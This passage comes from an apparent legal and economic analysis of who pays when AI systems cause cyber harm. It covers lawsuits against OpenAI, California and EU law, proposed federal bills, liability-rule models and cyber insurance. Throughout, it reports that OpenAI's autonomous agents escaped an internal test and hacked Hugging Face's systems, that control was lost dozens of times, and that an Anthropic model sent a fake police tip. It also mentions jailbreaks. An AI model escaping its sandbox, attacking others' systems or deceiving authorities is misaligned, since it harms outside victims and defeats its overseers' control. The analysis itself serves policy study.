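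A developer that loses on all these points may also have to pay the criminal's share of the loss, because the developer is the one the victim can find. In California, each wrongdoer can be liable for the victim's entire economic loss.

### Damage, and the limits on financial loss

Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. It imposes no general duty to avoid causing strangers purely financial loss, meaning lost income or extra expense that does not result from injury or damage to their own property. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to a huge gas leak near Los Angeles that drove thousands of residents from their homes. Local businesses lost customers but could not recover the lost income because the gas had not damaged their property.

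Most cyber losses resemble those businesses' losses. If an attacker encrypts a clinic's records, the clinic loses appointments and pays for investigators, and perhaps a ransom. To recover that money, it would have to argue that encrypted records count as damaged property, which courts have disagreed about. A patient hurt by a delayed operation would have a much stronger claim on this point. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its machines so badly that it had to rebuild them, but the cost of advising users to change their access tokens is harder to describe as property damage.

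Customers face a different limit, because they have agreed to a contract. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use capped its liability at $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous year, whichever was more. Someone paying $20 a month who lost $1 million through a flaw in the product could claim at most $240, unless a court refused to enforce the cap. The cap does not bind people who never agreed to the terms. California also lets consumers claim statutory damages of roughly $100 to $800 each when a company's poor security exposes certain kinds of personal data. An email address counts only if it is exposed along with a password or similar information that gives access to the account, so a leak like the one at Mixpanel, which exposed no passwords, would probably not qualify.

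### Hacking statutes and the problem of intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, lets a victim sue for financial loss, including the cost of responding to a break-in, if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. But the defendant must have accessed the computer intentionally, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the same acts by a person would probably fall under the CFAA.

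No court has decided how to find intent when a program breaks into a computer system without being told to, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The closest recent ruling came on 5 August, when a federal appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act claim over AI agents built by the search company Perplexity. Those agents were acting for human users who had Amazon accounts, so the ruling does little to settle the question for an agent acting without instructions.

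The CFAA also expressly bars civil suits for the negligent design of software. Someone harmed by a criminal using a hosted or downloaded model could sue the criminal under the act, but could not sue the developer under it for building the model carelessly.

California's hacking statute covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a system, or causes someone else to access it, without permission. The owner can recover the cost of checking what the intruder altered, and much of Hugging Face's clean-up was work of this kind. Hugging Face, or Nvidia if the purchase goes through, may still bring that claim until the three-year limit expires in July 2029.

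### The two lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI violated the state hacking statute and planted a "computer contaminant" in Hugging Face's systems, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports LASST's argument that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding the facts, and the warnings in May, June and July are the obvious evidence for it.

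LASST, which was not hacked itself, is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law allows a suit over a business practice that breaks another law, provided the plaintiff has itself lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public on the breach. That time may count as a loss, because the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as one in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023).

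The suit asks for injunctions and lawyers' fees but not damages, which private plaintiffs cannot get under the Unfair Competition Law. One injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, whether directly or through its agents. If nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing in July, such an order might not have prevented the attack. Other injunctions would cover unfair practices more broadly, and LASST argues that making outsiders bear the cost of unsafe decisions is itself unfair. If a court agreed, it would come close to making an externality unlawful. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

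California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case in the same court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its precautions. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

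California is suing OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that threatens the health or safety of many people. The state wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

Neither penalties nor surrendered profits would be based on what the victims lost. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law run up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 incidents counted once each would cost OpenAI at most $200,000. If the court counted each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as a violation, the maximum would be $1.75 million, and if it counted every customer whom OpenAI misled, the total could be far higher. Surrendered profits depend on the developer's gain, which is hard to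 determine for an internal test. If a careless test earned nothing, the developer would have no profits to surrender, even if the test ruined a hundred clinics.

A public nuisance claim might do more, because a court can order a defendant to pay for removing the hazard. After losing a California case over lead paint, three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, mostly to clean up old houses. The complaint says computer users should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments, and a fund for their defences would fit that argument. But other courts have resisted extending the doctrine. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

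Neither case appears to have produced a ruling yet. Even if both succeed, Hugging Face and the other victims will have to bring their own claims to be compensated.

### California's AI statutes

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026. The law prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It is most useful against a developer whose own agents did the damage.

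AB 316 removes the defence that "our agents did this on their own", but the victim still has to prove the claim. A developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its model did not cause it or that someone else was at fault. It is unclear whether the law helps plaintiffs prove intent. Under the hacking statute they still have to show that somebody acted knowingly, which is presumably why LASST also alleges willful blindness.

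SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, deals mainly with transparency. Schwarcz and Wolff stress that it limits penalties to $1 million even for catastrophes large enough to meet its reporting threshold. The penalty is for breaking the law's rules, such as failing to report an incident or to follow a published safety framework, and the cap does not limit what victims can claim in an ordinary lawsuit. The penalty is negligible as a charge for harm. If the hypothetical developer broke one of these rules during the $10 billion attack, a $1 million penalty at a 1% yearly chance would add $10,000 to its expected costs, compared with $50 million of expected harm.

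Schwarcz and Wolff approve of the emphasis on transparency. They doubt that liability makes most AI systems safer, but expect mandatory reporting would at least produce the data that insurers and regulators lack. Liability for cyber harms depends on that kind of disclosure.

### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states implement through national law, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage caused by defective products, whether or not they took reasonable care. Software now counts as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and its cybersecurity is considered in deciding this.

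The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A criminal's part in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defect, and the manufacturer cannot exclude that liability by contract.

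The definition of damage is much narrower. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes purely financial losses, breaches of privacy, and damage to property or data used only for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim. Hugging Face could recover nothing, because it is a company and because the model that attacked it was in an internal test and not on the market.

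A patient injured when criminals used a hosted model to shut down a hospital could claim under the directive, but would have to persuade a court that a model is defective because it helps criminals. The hospital could not claim for its own losses. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may shield some publishers of open weights. The directive works best against a flawed AI product that destroys a customer's own files. If the flaw only leaks the files, the customer has to rely on data protection law.

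The European Commission proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies must still rely on national negligence law, which varies a good deal. French law, for instance, compensates purely financial loss far more readily than German law does.

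### The Trump administration's bet on liability

The Trump administration prefers relying on existing liability law to writing new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, agrees. On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but did not say what would happen if they failed to comply.

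Lawyers doubt that existing law can make developers pay for these harms. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that "no one could be liable under current law". Ben Hayum, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

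The doubts seem justified for most cyber harms, at least until Congress passes one of the pending bills. A negligence suit by Hugging Face is the easiest case, and it might well succeed in part. The administration's policy would leave most victims of misuse uncompensated.

The task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such limits would not conflict with the reliance on lawsuits if they covered only government penalties and victims could still sue.

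### What developers changed after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI told Boone that since July it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. Besides the three cases it found in its own records, Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. These are the companies' own accounts, and although Anthropic's disclosures show that it looked for problems, they don't show that it now tests more safely.

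The lawsuits are unlikely to have caused OpenAI to stop training and running the research models, because it did so on 25 July, more than two months before LASST sued. It could still have stopped because it feared a suit from Hugging Face. But AB 316 had been in force for more than six months when the attack took place, and the prospect of liability had not stopped the tests in May, June or early July.

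Reputation and government pressure are at least equally plausible explanations. OpenAI faced intense press coverage and, soon after, investigations by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several states. The government had also shown that it could keep models off the market. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, according to Lawfare. A delayed model could cost a developer far more than Hugging Face's clean-up bill.

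A better test would compare developers that got similar publicity but faced different legal risks, or check whether developers change their conduct after a court first makes one pay. So far no court is known to have made a developer pay over an attack by an AI agent.

Liability could also discourage some of the changes OpenAI lists. LASST built much of its complaint from OpenAI's own technical report and the METR investigation OpenAI had allowed. Another developer's lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer.

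## Choosing a liability rule

A legislature could close many of the gaps in current law. It would have to choose between keeping negligence and adopting strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. The choice affects how much care developers take and how much risky work they do. Neither rule is fully effective when a developer cannot pay for the harm it causes.

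### Care under each rule

The standard analysis is by the economist Steven Shavell, in "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980). Let x be a firm's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L the loss to others if the accident happens. Society wants the x that minimises

x + p(x)L

which is the cost of care plus the expected loss.

The hypothetical developer's rare attack has a 1% yearly chance and would cost $10 billion. Half of that loss is attributable to the model, so the example assumes that courts would hold the developer liable for $5 billion. It also assumes that the developer has $2 billion in assets and can buy extra precautions at three prices, and that courts applying negligence would treat the $15 million option as reasonable care. The amounts below are in millions of dollars a year.

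| Extra care (hypothetical) | Chance of attack | Expected harm | Cost to society | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 40 | 45 | 21 | 21 |
| 15 | 0.4% | 20 | 35 | 23 | 15 |
| 30 | 0.2% | 10 | 40 | 34 | 30 |

The $15 million option is best for society. A developer able to pay the full $5 billion would choose it under either rule. Under strict liability the developer's costs would equal society's, and under negligence it would owe no damages once it had spent the $15 million.

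With only $2 billion in assets, the developer buys no extra care under strict liability, because the $15 million option would cut its expected payments by just $12 million. Under negligence it still buys the option, because doing so removes its entire $20 million expected liability. Shavell described this advantage of negligence in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986). In this example, the developer needs more than $1.5 billion to take proper care under negligence, and more than $2.5 billion under strict liability.

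But the advantage depends on courts knowing that $15 million is the right amount and on victims being able to prove that the developer spent less. Strict liability requires neither. The developer weighs the cost of each precaution against the payments it expects to make, and it knows its systems far better than a judge does. This is a strong reason to prefer strict liability for developers that can pay or have enough insurance.

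### How much risky work developers do

Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care can ignore the harm that remains. Let s be the number of security tests it runs and b(s) their value to the developer. If x and p(x)L are now the cost of care and the expected loss for each test, society wants to maximise

b(s) − s[x + p(x)L]

but a careful developer under negligence leaves out p(x)L, because outsiders bear it.

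In the first section's example, better isolation reduced the expected loss from $10,000 a run to $2,000. Suppose the isolation costs $5,000 a run. Under negligence, the developer pays for the isolation and carries out every run worth more than $5,000. Under strict liability, it must also cover the remaining $2,000 expected loss, so it drops any run worth less than $7,000. If 1,000 runs a year are worth $6,000 each, under negligence the developer gains $1 million a year from them while outsiders lose an expected $2 million.

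Courts seldom ask whether a test was worth running at all, though in principle they could. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip justified the risk or needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably examine a developer's safeguards but not question the decision to train a model that can hack. This matters most if AI agents remain dangerous even when companies use them carefully. That possibility leads Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, to ask whether negligence is an adequate framework.

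Strict liability has a similar weakness on the victims' side. Victims who expect full compensation have less reason to limit their own exposure, for example by keeping fewer services on the open internet. A defence based on victims' carelessness would encourage them to secure those services, but not to run fewer of them. Shavell showed that no ordinary liability rule leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity. For frontier AI, the developer's activity level seems more important, since one careless test can reach thousands of potential victims.

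### When custom sets the standard

Courts may demand more than an industry's usual practice, as they did when they held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios. Still, a judge who has never seen a safe hacking test is likely to start with what other developers do. Suppose every developer in the example spends $5 million on extra care and courts accept this as reasonable. Moving to the $15 million option would cost a developer another $10 million and save it nothing in damages. Developers would therefore have no financial reason to move, and expected harm would stay at $40 million a year instead of falling to $20 million.

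Such a standard can last a long time. If a developer invents a better precaution, courts may expect it to use that precaution everywhere, which gives developers a legal reason not to look for one.

Weil criticises a position that Anthropic took in the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Anthropic accepted that a developer should be liable for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and the shortfall contributed to the harm. Weil replies that nobody yet knows how to make frontier models safe, so the best existing practices may not be good enough, and the right decision might be to delay a model's release. A developer that followed every standard procedure would probably escape a negligence claim over a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), even if its engineers had expected the safeguards to fail.

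### Strict liability with punitive damages

Weil would apply strict liability to frontier AI, as American courts already do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Courts impose strict liability for activities they consider abnormally dangerous, meaning uncommon activities that create large risks for others even when people do them carefully. In principle, courts could treat frontier AI as one of these activities without a new statute.

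The doctrine can also cover crimes by outsiders. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives storage site to hide their theft, and Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the companies responsible for the site were strictly liable for the damage. A court could reason the same way about stolen model weights.

Cyber losses fit the doctrine less well in other respects. It mainly covers physical harm, so a clinic whose records were encrypted might still get no compensation for its lost income. Strict liability also doesn't solve the causation problem, so all 200 victims in the frequent scenario would still lose their cases. A statute could instead award each victim the attributable 20% of their loss, or $200,000, so that the developer would pay the full $40 million. Some American states already do something similar for patients whose doctors reduced their chance of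 recovery.

For losses larger than a developer can pay, Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts normally use to punish malicious or outrageous conduct. Under this proposal, when a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would also charge the developer for the uninsurable risk it had taken. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, but the deceit is also evidence that the system could do much worse elsewhere.

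The hypothetical developer would owe $5 billion for the rare attack but could pay only $2 billion. Since the attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected shortfall is $30 million a year. If the developer has a near miss once every five years on average, a punitive award of $150 million each time would make up the difference. If precautions reduce near misses and catastrophes in the same proportion, the $15 million option would save the developer $18 million a year in punitive damages on top of the $12 million in ordinary damages, so it would be well worth buying.

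This use of punitive damages works only if there are enough near misses. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can charge for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, the damages would be too small to deal with the most extreme risks. AI might produce few near misses if dangerous systems behave well until they have a chance to do serious damage.

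The award would also be difficult to estimate. The yearly chance of the rare attack in the second section could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, so the right award for each near miss could be anywhere from $15 million to $750 million.

American constitutional law is probably the largest obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. If a near miss did $5 million of damage, a $150 million punitive award would be 30 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. A statute could drop the usual requirement of malice, but it could not override these limits. Weil's idea makes economic sense, but courts could probably apply it only on a small scale.

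### Exclusive liability with a cap

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) borrows a different scheme from nuclear power law. Developers would be strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer, not from the cloud provider or the business using the model. It would also be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance for it.

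Under exclusive liability, victims don't have to work out whom to sue, and several companies don't have to insure against the same loss. But a business that carelessly gives an AI agent access to its systems would face no claims from victims. The developer would have to control such customers itself, by setting conditions or charging them more.

A cap helps insurers because they know the most they could lose, but it can undo much of the incentive to take care. With a cap of $1 billion, the hypothetical developer would expect to pay only $10 million a year for the rare attack. The $15 million option would save it only $6 million, so the developer would not buy it. Weil argues that a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. That goes a little too far, because a cap weakens the incentive only if it is below the developer's assets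 and insurance combined. Bankruptcy already removes the incentive to prevent losses above that level.

The 200 ordinary attacks would not be critical occurrences, so existing law would still govern liability for the $40 million. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify because it caused no catastrophe, but a court would have to decide whether it easily could have.

### Making rivals pay the remainder

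Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that a developer's rivals pay any damages it cannot pay itself. The idea comes from state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers cover the claims of one that fails. A formula would set each developer's share by its riskiness, based on inputs such as its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI.

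In the running example, the rivals would owe the missing $3 billion. Their expected cost is $30 million a year, and the $15 million option would reduce it by $18 million. The developer will not buy the option by itself because it would lose $3 million. Its rivals could contribute more than $3 million and still save money, or press it to buy the option anyway. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices, allow outside audits and share tools for controlling their models, and suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law.

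The rivals would have to find out what was happening inside each other's tests, when in July even OpenAI's own leaders did not fully understand what was happening inside theirs. Each rival would also prefer that another paid for the precautions. The inputs Friedman suggests mostly measure a company's size. If the formula used only those, a developer that isolated its tests properly would owe as much as a careless one with the same computing power and revenue, so the formula would also need audit results.

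Developers might take less care if others pay for their disasters. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would pay only after the responsible developer had used up everything it had, so it would lose as much as it does now. Friedman also considers an exception in which rivals would pay earlier, perhaps as a loan, if the developer is close to a major safety breakthrough and its failure might leave everyone worse off. That exception would be hard to police, since any failing developer could claim to be close to a breakthrough.

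Friedman's scheme also depends on the underlying liability law. If a court finds that the rare attack would probably have happened without the model, neither the developer nor its rivals owe anything.

### The proposals on each route to harm

The three proposals do different amounts for each of the four routes from a model to a loss:

| Route | Strict liability with punitive damages (Weil) | Capped, exclusive liability (Trout) | Shared residual liability (Friedman) |
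|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own model attacks | Works well, and a small attack can count as a near miss | Covers catastrophes and near-catastrophes | Covers losses the developer cannot pay |
| Misuse of a hosted model | Reaches careful developers, but victims must still prove causation | Gives victims of a catastrophe one defendant | Helps only if the developer is liable |
| Downloaded or stolen weights | Could reach the developer if victims can identify the model | Could reach the developer if victims can identify the model | Helps if the developer belongs to the scheme |
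| Flawed product harms customers | Adds little to contract and product law | Rarely applies | Rarely applies |

A statute could make the most difference in cases of misuse. The research institute LawAI told US senators that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI. But of these proposals, only Weil's would collect anything for the hypothetical developer's frequent harm, and only if combined with proportional damages for causation and a right to recover financial loss.

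### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover operators and developers of AI agents. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and the developer did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Liability would be both criminal and civil for each, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government.

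The test for developers is close to ordinary negligence. A company that runs a hacking benchmark would struggle to deny knowing that its agents can hack, so a case over the July attack would depend on whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable. Two days before the announcement, Hawley described a bill covering "reckless design", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Because recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk and is much harder to prove than negligence, changing a few words in the test could decide whether most victims win.

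The bill could avoid one of the main limits of negligence law by letting victims recover purely financial losses from developers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already lets victims recover such losses from hackers, but Congress would also have to address that act's bar on suits over negligent software design.

Murphy says that executives could go to prison. That threat could influence a company with too little money to be deterred by damages, because its executives would still want to avoid prison. But prosecutors would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the threat might make staff less willing to write down their worries about a test.

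On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act, which Targeted News Service expands as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, a rule known as strict liability. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, had urged the same rule at Hawley's hearing a week earlier.

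Under the CLAIM Act, Hugging Face would not have to show which of OpenAI's decisions was careless. How much the act would help a hospital attacked by criminals is less certain, and will depend on whether the final text covers an agent working for a criminal and on what the hospital must prove about causation.

Anthropic's draft federal bill mainly aims to prevent harm. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and allow independent evaluations. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports no new right for victims to sue. The bill could still affect lawsuits, since the published findings would help victims prove that a developer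 knew of a danger, and developers could cite good results as evidence of care. The hypothetical developer's 200 attacks, at $1 million each, would cause $200 million in damage, far below the threshold for blocking a model.

Some earlier bills would make AI liability more like product liability. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would allow claims for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects, according to Drug and Device Law Blog (2025). Liability for dangerous defects would be strict. The bill would probably be most useful to customers with a flawed AI product. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and the businesses deploying their models to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*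 (2026). The draft could settle whether a developer owes a duty of care to victims of misuse.

A federal bill could also take rights away from victims. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would create a duty of care but override state AI laws. If the override covered AB 316, developers in California might regain the defence that an AI acted on its own. A 2025 draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball would restrict state rules on how developers design and release models but preserve general state law, including the common law. Under Ball's draft, victims would keep the claims they have today, but most of the gaps in current law would remain.

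### Victims who already have insurance

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that strict enterprise liability, which makes a business pay for all the harm its activities cause, largely duplicates insurance that victims already hold. A company with cyber insurance can claim from its own insurer quickly, without proving anything about an AI model. Suing a developer for the same money is slower and more expensive, and the developer's customers pay for it through higher prices.

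By common estimates, legal expenses take around half of what defendants and their insurers pay in American tort cases. If so, paying the hypothetical developer's victims $40 million would require another $40 million in legal expenses. Suppose the rule led the developer to prevent a fraction f of the harm, and legal expenses fell in proportion. Society would save $40 million × f in harm and spend $40 million × (1 − f) on litigation. The rule would have to prevent more than half the harm to be worthwhile, even before counting the cost of the precautions.

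But a victim's own insurance gives the developer no reason to be careful. If the insurer pays and nobody charges the developer, the loss has only moved from the victim to the insurer. An insurer that has paid a claim can usually sue the party responsible, but it needs a liability rule under which it can win. Many victims also have too little cyber insurance or none. Geistfeld's objection is persuasive for frequent small losses, where a levy might charge the developer at less expense than a lawsuit. It is much weaker for a rare attack that causes billions in losses, because legal costs need not grow in proportion to the loss.

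### Useful tools that developers might withhold

A developer that must pay for the harm from every misuse may refuse too many legitimate requests. Weil answers that if a product's benefits are larger than its harm, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for that harm. Liability would then slow a product down only when its expected harm came close to its benefits, which is when society should want the developer to hesitate.

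This answer works when customers receive the benefits, but defensive work often helps people who pay nothing. Suppose a group of security researchers pays a developer $1,000, their work saves outsiders $3,000, and the expected harm from misuse is $2,000. Allowing the work is good for society, but a strictly liable developer would block it to avoid losing $1,000. The subsidy for defensive work described in the second section would correct this. Without it, strict liability could worsen the problem Hugging Face had with safety filters. A negligence rule would lead developers to block less defensive work, provided courts counted the benefit to defenders when deciding what was reasonable.

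### Charging the user instead

Eastland points out that a model's behaviour depends on the company that uses it as well as on its developer. A bank that gives an agent access to all of its systems can often limit the danger more cheaply than the developer, because the bank knows which permissions the agent needs. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, the bank would have less reason to limit the agent's access.

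The AI LEAD Act offers one way to divide responsibility. Businesses deploying a model could be liable if they substantially modified it or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. Otherwise, they could ask to leave a lawsuit if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). That rule gives victims somebody who can pay, but it seems too generous to a business that is careless about the permissions it gives a model but doesn't modify or intentionally misuse it.

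When the user is an ordinary business, the choice of defendant matters less than it appears to, because the developer and the business can agree in their contract that the business will reimburse the developer for losses caused by bad permissions. Such an agreement doesn't help when the user is a criminal, because holding only the user liable then leaves the victim with the loss.

### Models that anyone can download

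Liability works least well for downloadable models. A small research group that publishes weights might have $10 million in assets. If it faced a 1% yearly chance of owing $5 billion, its expected payment would be $100,000 a year, compared with $50 million of expected harm. Strict liability would therefore give it almost no financial reason to take care. Friedman's scheme could cover the shortfall, but the large developers would then pay for models they didn't control.

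Other publishers are abroad, such as China's Moonshot AI. 葉 reports that the British security company Mindgard got Moonshot's downloadable model, Kimi K3, to give dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. An American victim could sue a foreign publisher, but collecting the money would be hard if the publisher had few assets in the United States. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

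A rule that reaches only wealthy domestic publishers could discourage them from releasing weights, while attackers switch to models from elsewhere. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes this.

The objection does not justify exempting every publisher. A rich company can pay damages, and it can still prevent harm by testing a model before releasing the weights. Strict liability for the share of harm attributable to the release would give it a reason to test, and that share would be small if equally capable models were already free to download. Victims of models from insolvent or unreachable publishers would need compensation from another source.

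## What insurers cover, exclude and charge today

Insurance could pay some victims whom a lawsuit would not help, and many companies already have it. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, so an attacked hospital would claim on it for the cost of restoring its records. Third-party cover, or liability insurance, pays what the policyholder owes to others, so an AI developer that owed the hospital damages would claim on that.

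### How an insurer writes a policy

Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to take on a risk and on what terms. A company usually applies through a broker and answers questions about its business, past losses and security. Cyber insurers used to depend on long yearly questionnaires. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that they now also scan policyholders' systems continuously and have come to agree on requiring certain controls, such as a second proof of identity at login.

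An insurer that accepts the applicant sets a premium, a policy limit (the most it will pay), a deductible (the first part of each loss, which the policyholder bears) and a list of exclusions. After a loss, the policyholder reports a claim. If the policy covers it, the insurer pays the amount above the deductible, up to the limit. Under many professional liability policies, the cost of defence lawyers also counts towards the limit, so a long lawsuit leaves less money to compensate the victim. If the policyholder gave false answers on its application, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy.

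Insurers' usual questions would probably have missed the danger behind the July attack, because they are about outsiders breaking into the applicant's systems, and the danger was that OpenAI's own agents could get out. Trout suggests that insurers look for flaws in AI systems by attacking them, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant to destruction. That would help, but an insurer would also have needed to know how OpenAI's managers responded to the alerts in May and June.

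### When the victim's insurer pays

Suppose a clinic loses $1 million in one of the 200 attacks that criminals carry out each year with the hypothetical developer's model. The clinic pays the $50,000 deductible on its cyber policy, its insurer pays the remaining $950,000, and the developer pays nothing.

The insurer can try to get its money back through subrogation, the right to take over a policyholder's claim against whoever caused the loss. But it takes over the claim with all its weaknesses, so here it would lose on causation just as the clinic would. If the clinic was the developer's customer, a liability cap in their contract would normally bind the insurer too.

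Subrogation would matter much more if a statute awarded each victim the attributable 20% of its loss. A single clinic might not sue an AI company over $200,000. But an insurer that had paid 50 victims would hold claims worth $9.5 million and could use the same lawyers and experts for all of them. That would partly answer Geistfeld's objection about legal costs, because victims would get quick payment from their own insurers and the developer would still have to pay.

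### The policies a developer may already have

Trout identifies three kinds of policy that might respond when someone sues a developer.

Technology errors and omissions insurance, or tech E&O, covers mistakes in a technology company's products and services. It is well suited to claims from customers who lose money because an AI agent introduced a bug. The attack on Hugging Face is a poor fit because these policies usually cover work done for others, and OpenAI was running an internal test.

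Commercial general liability insurance covers bodily injury and damage to physical property. Under the standard American wording, electronic data is not physical property, so the policy would not cover a developer's liability for a clinic's encrypted records. It might cover the developer's liability to a patient hurt by a delayed operation.

Cyber insurance often combines first-party and third-party cover. The third-party cover normally applies when a failure of the policyholder's security harms someone else, for example by leaking customers' data or spreading malicious code. OpenAI could argue that the July attack was a failure of this kind, because the agents broke out through its own infrastructure. Trout thinks a cyber policy could also pay when a carelessly built agent creates a weakness in another company's systems, though this would be unusual.

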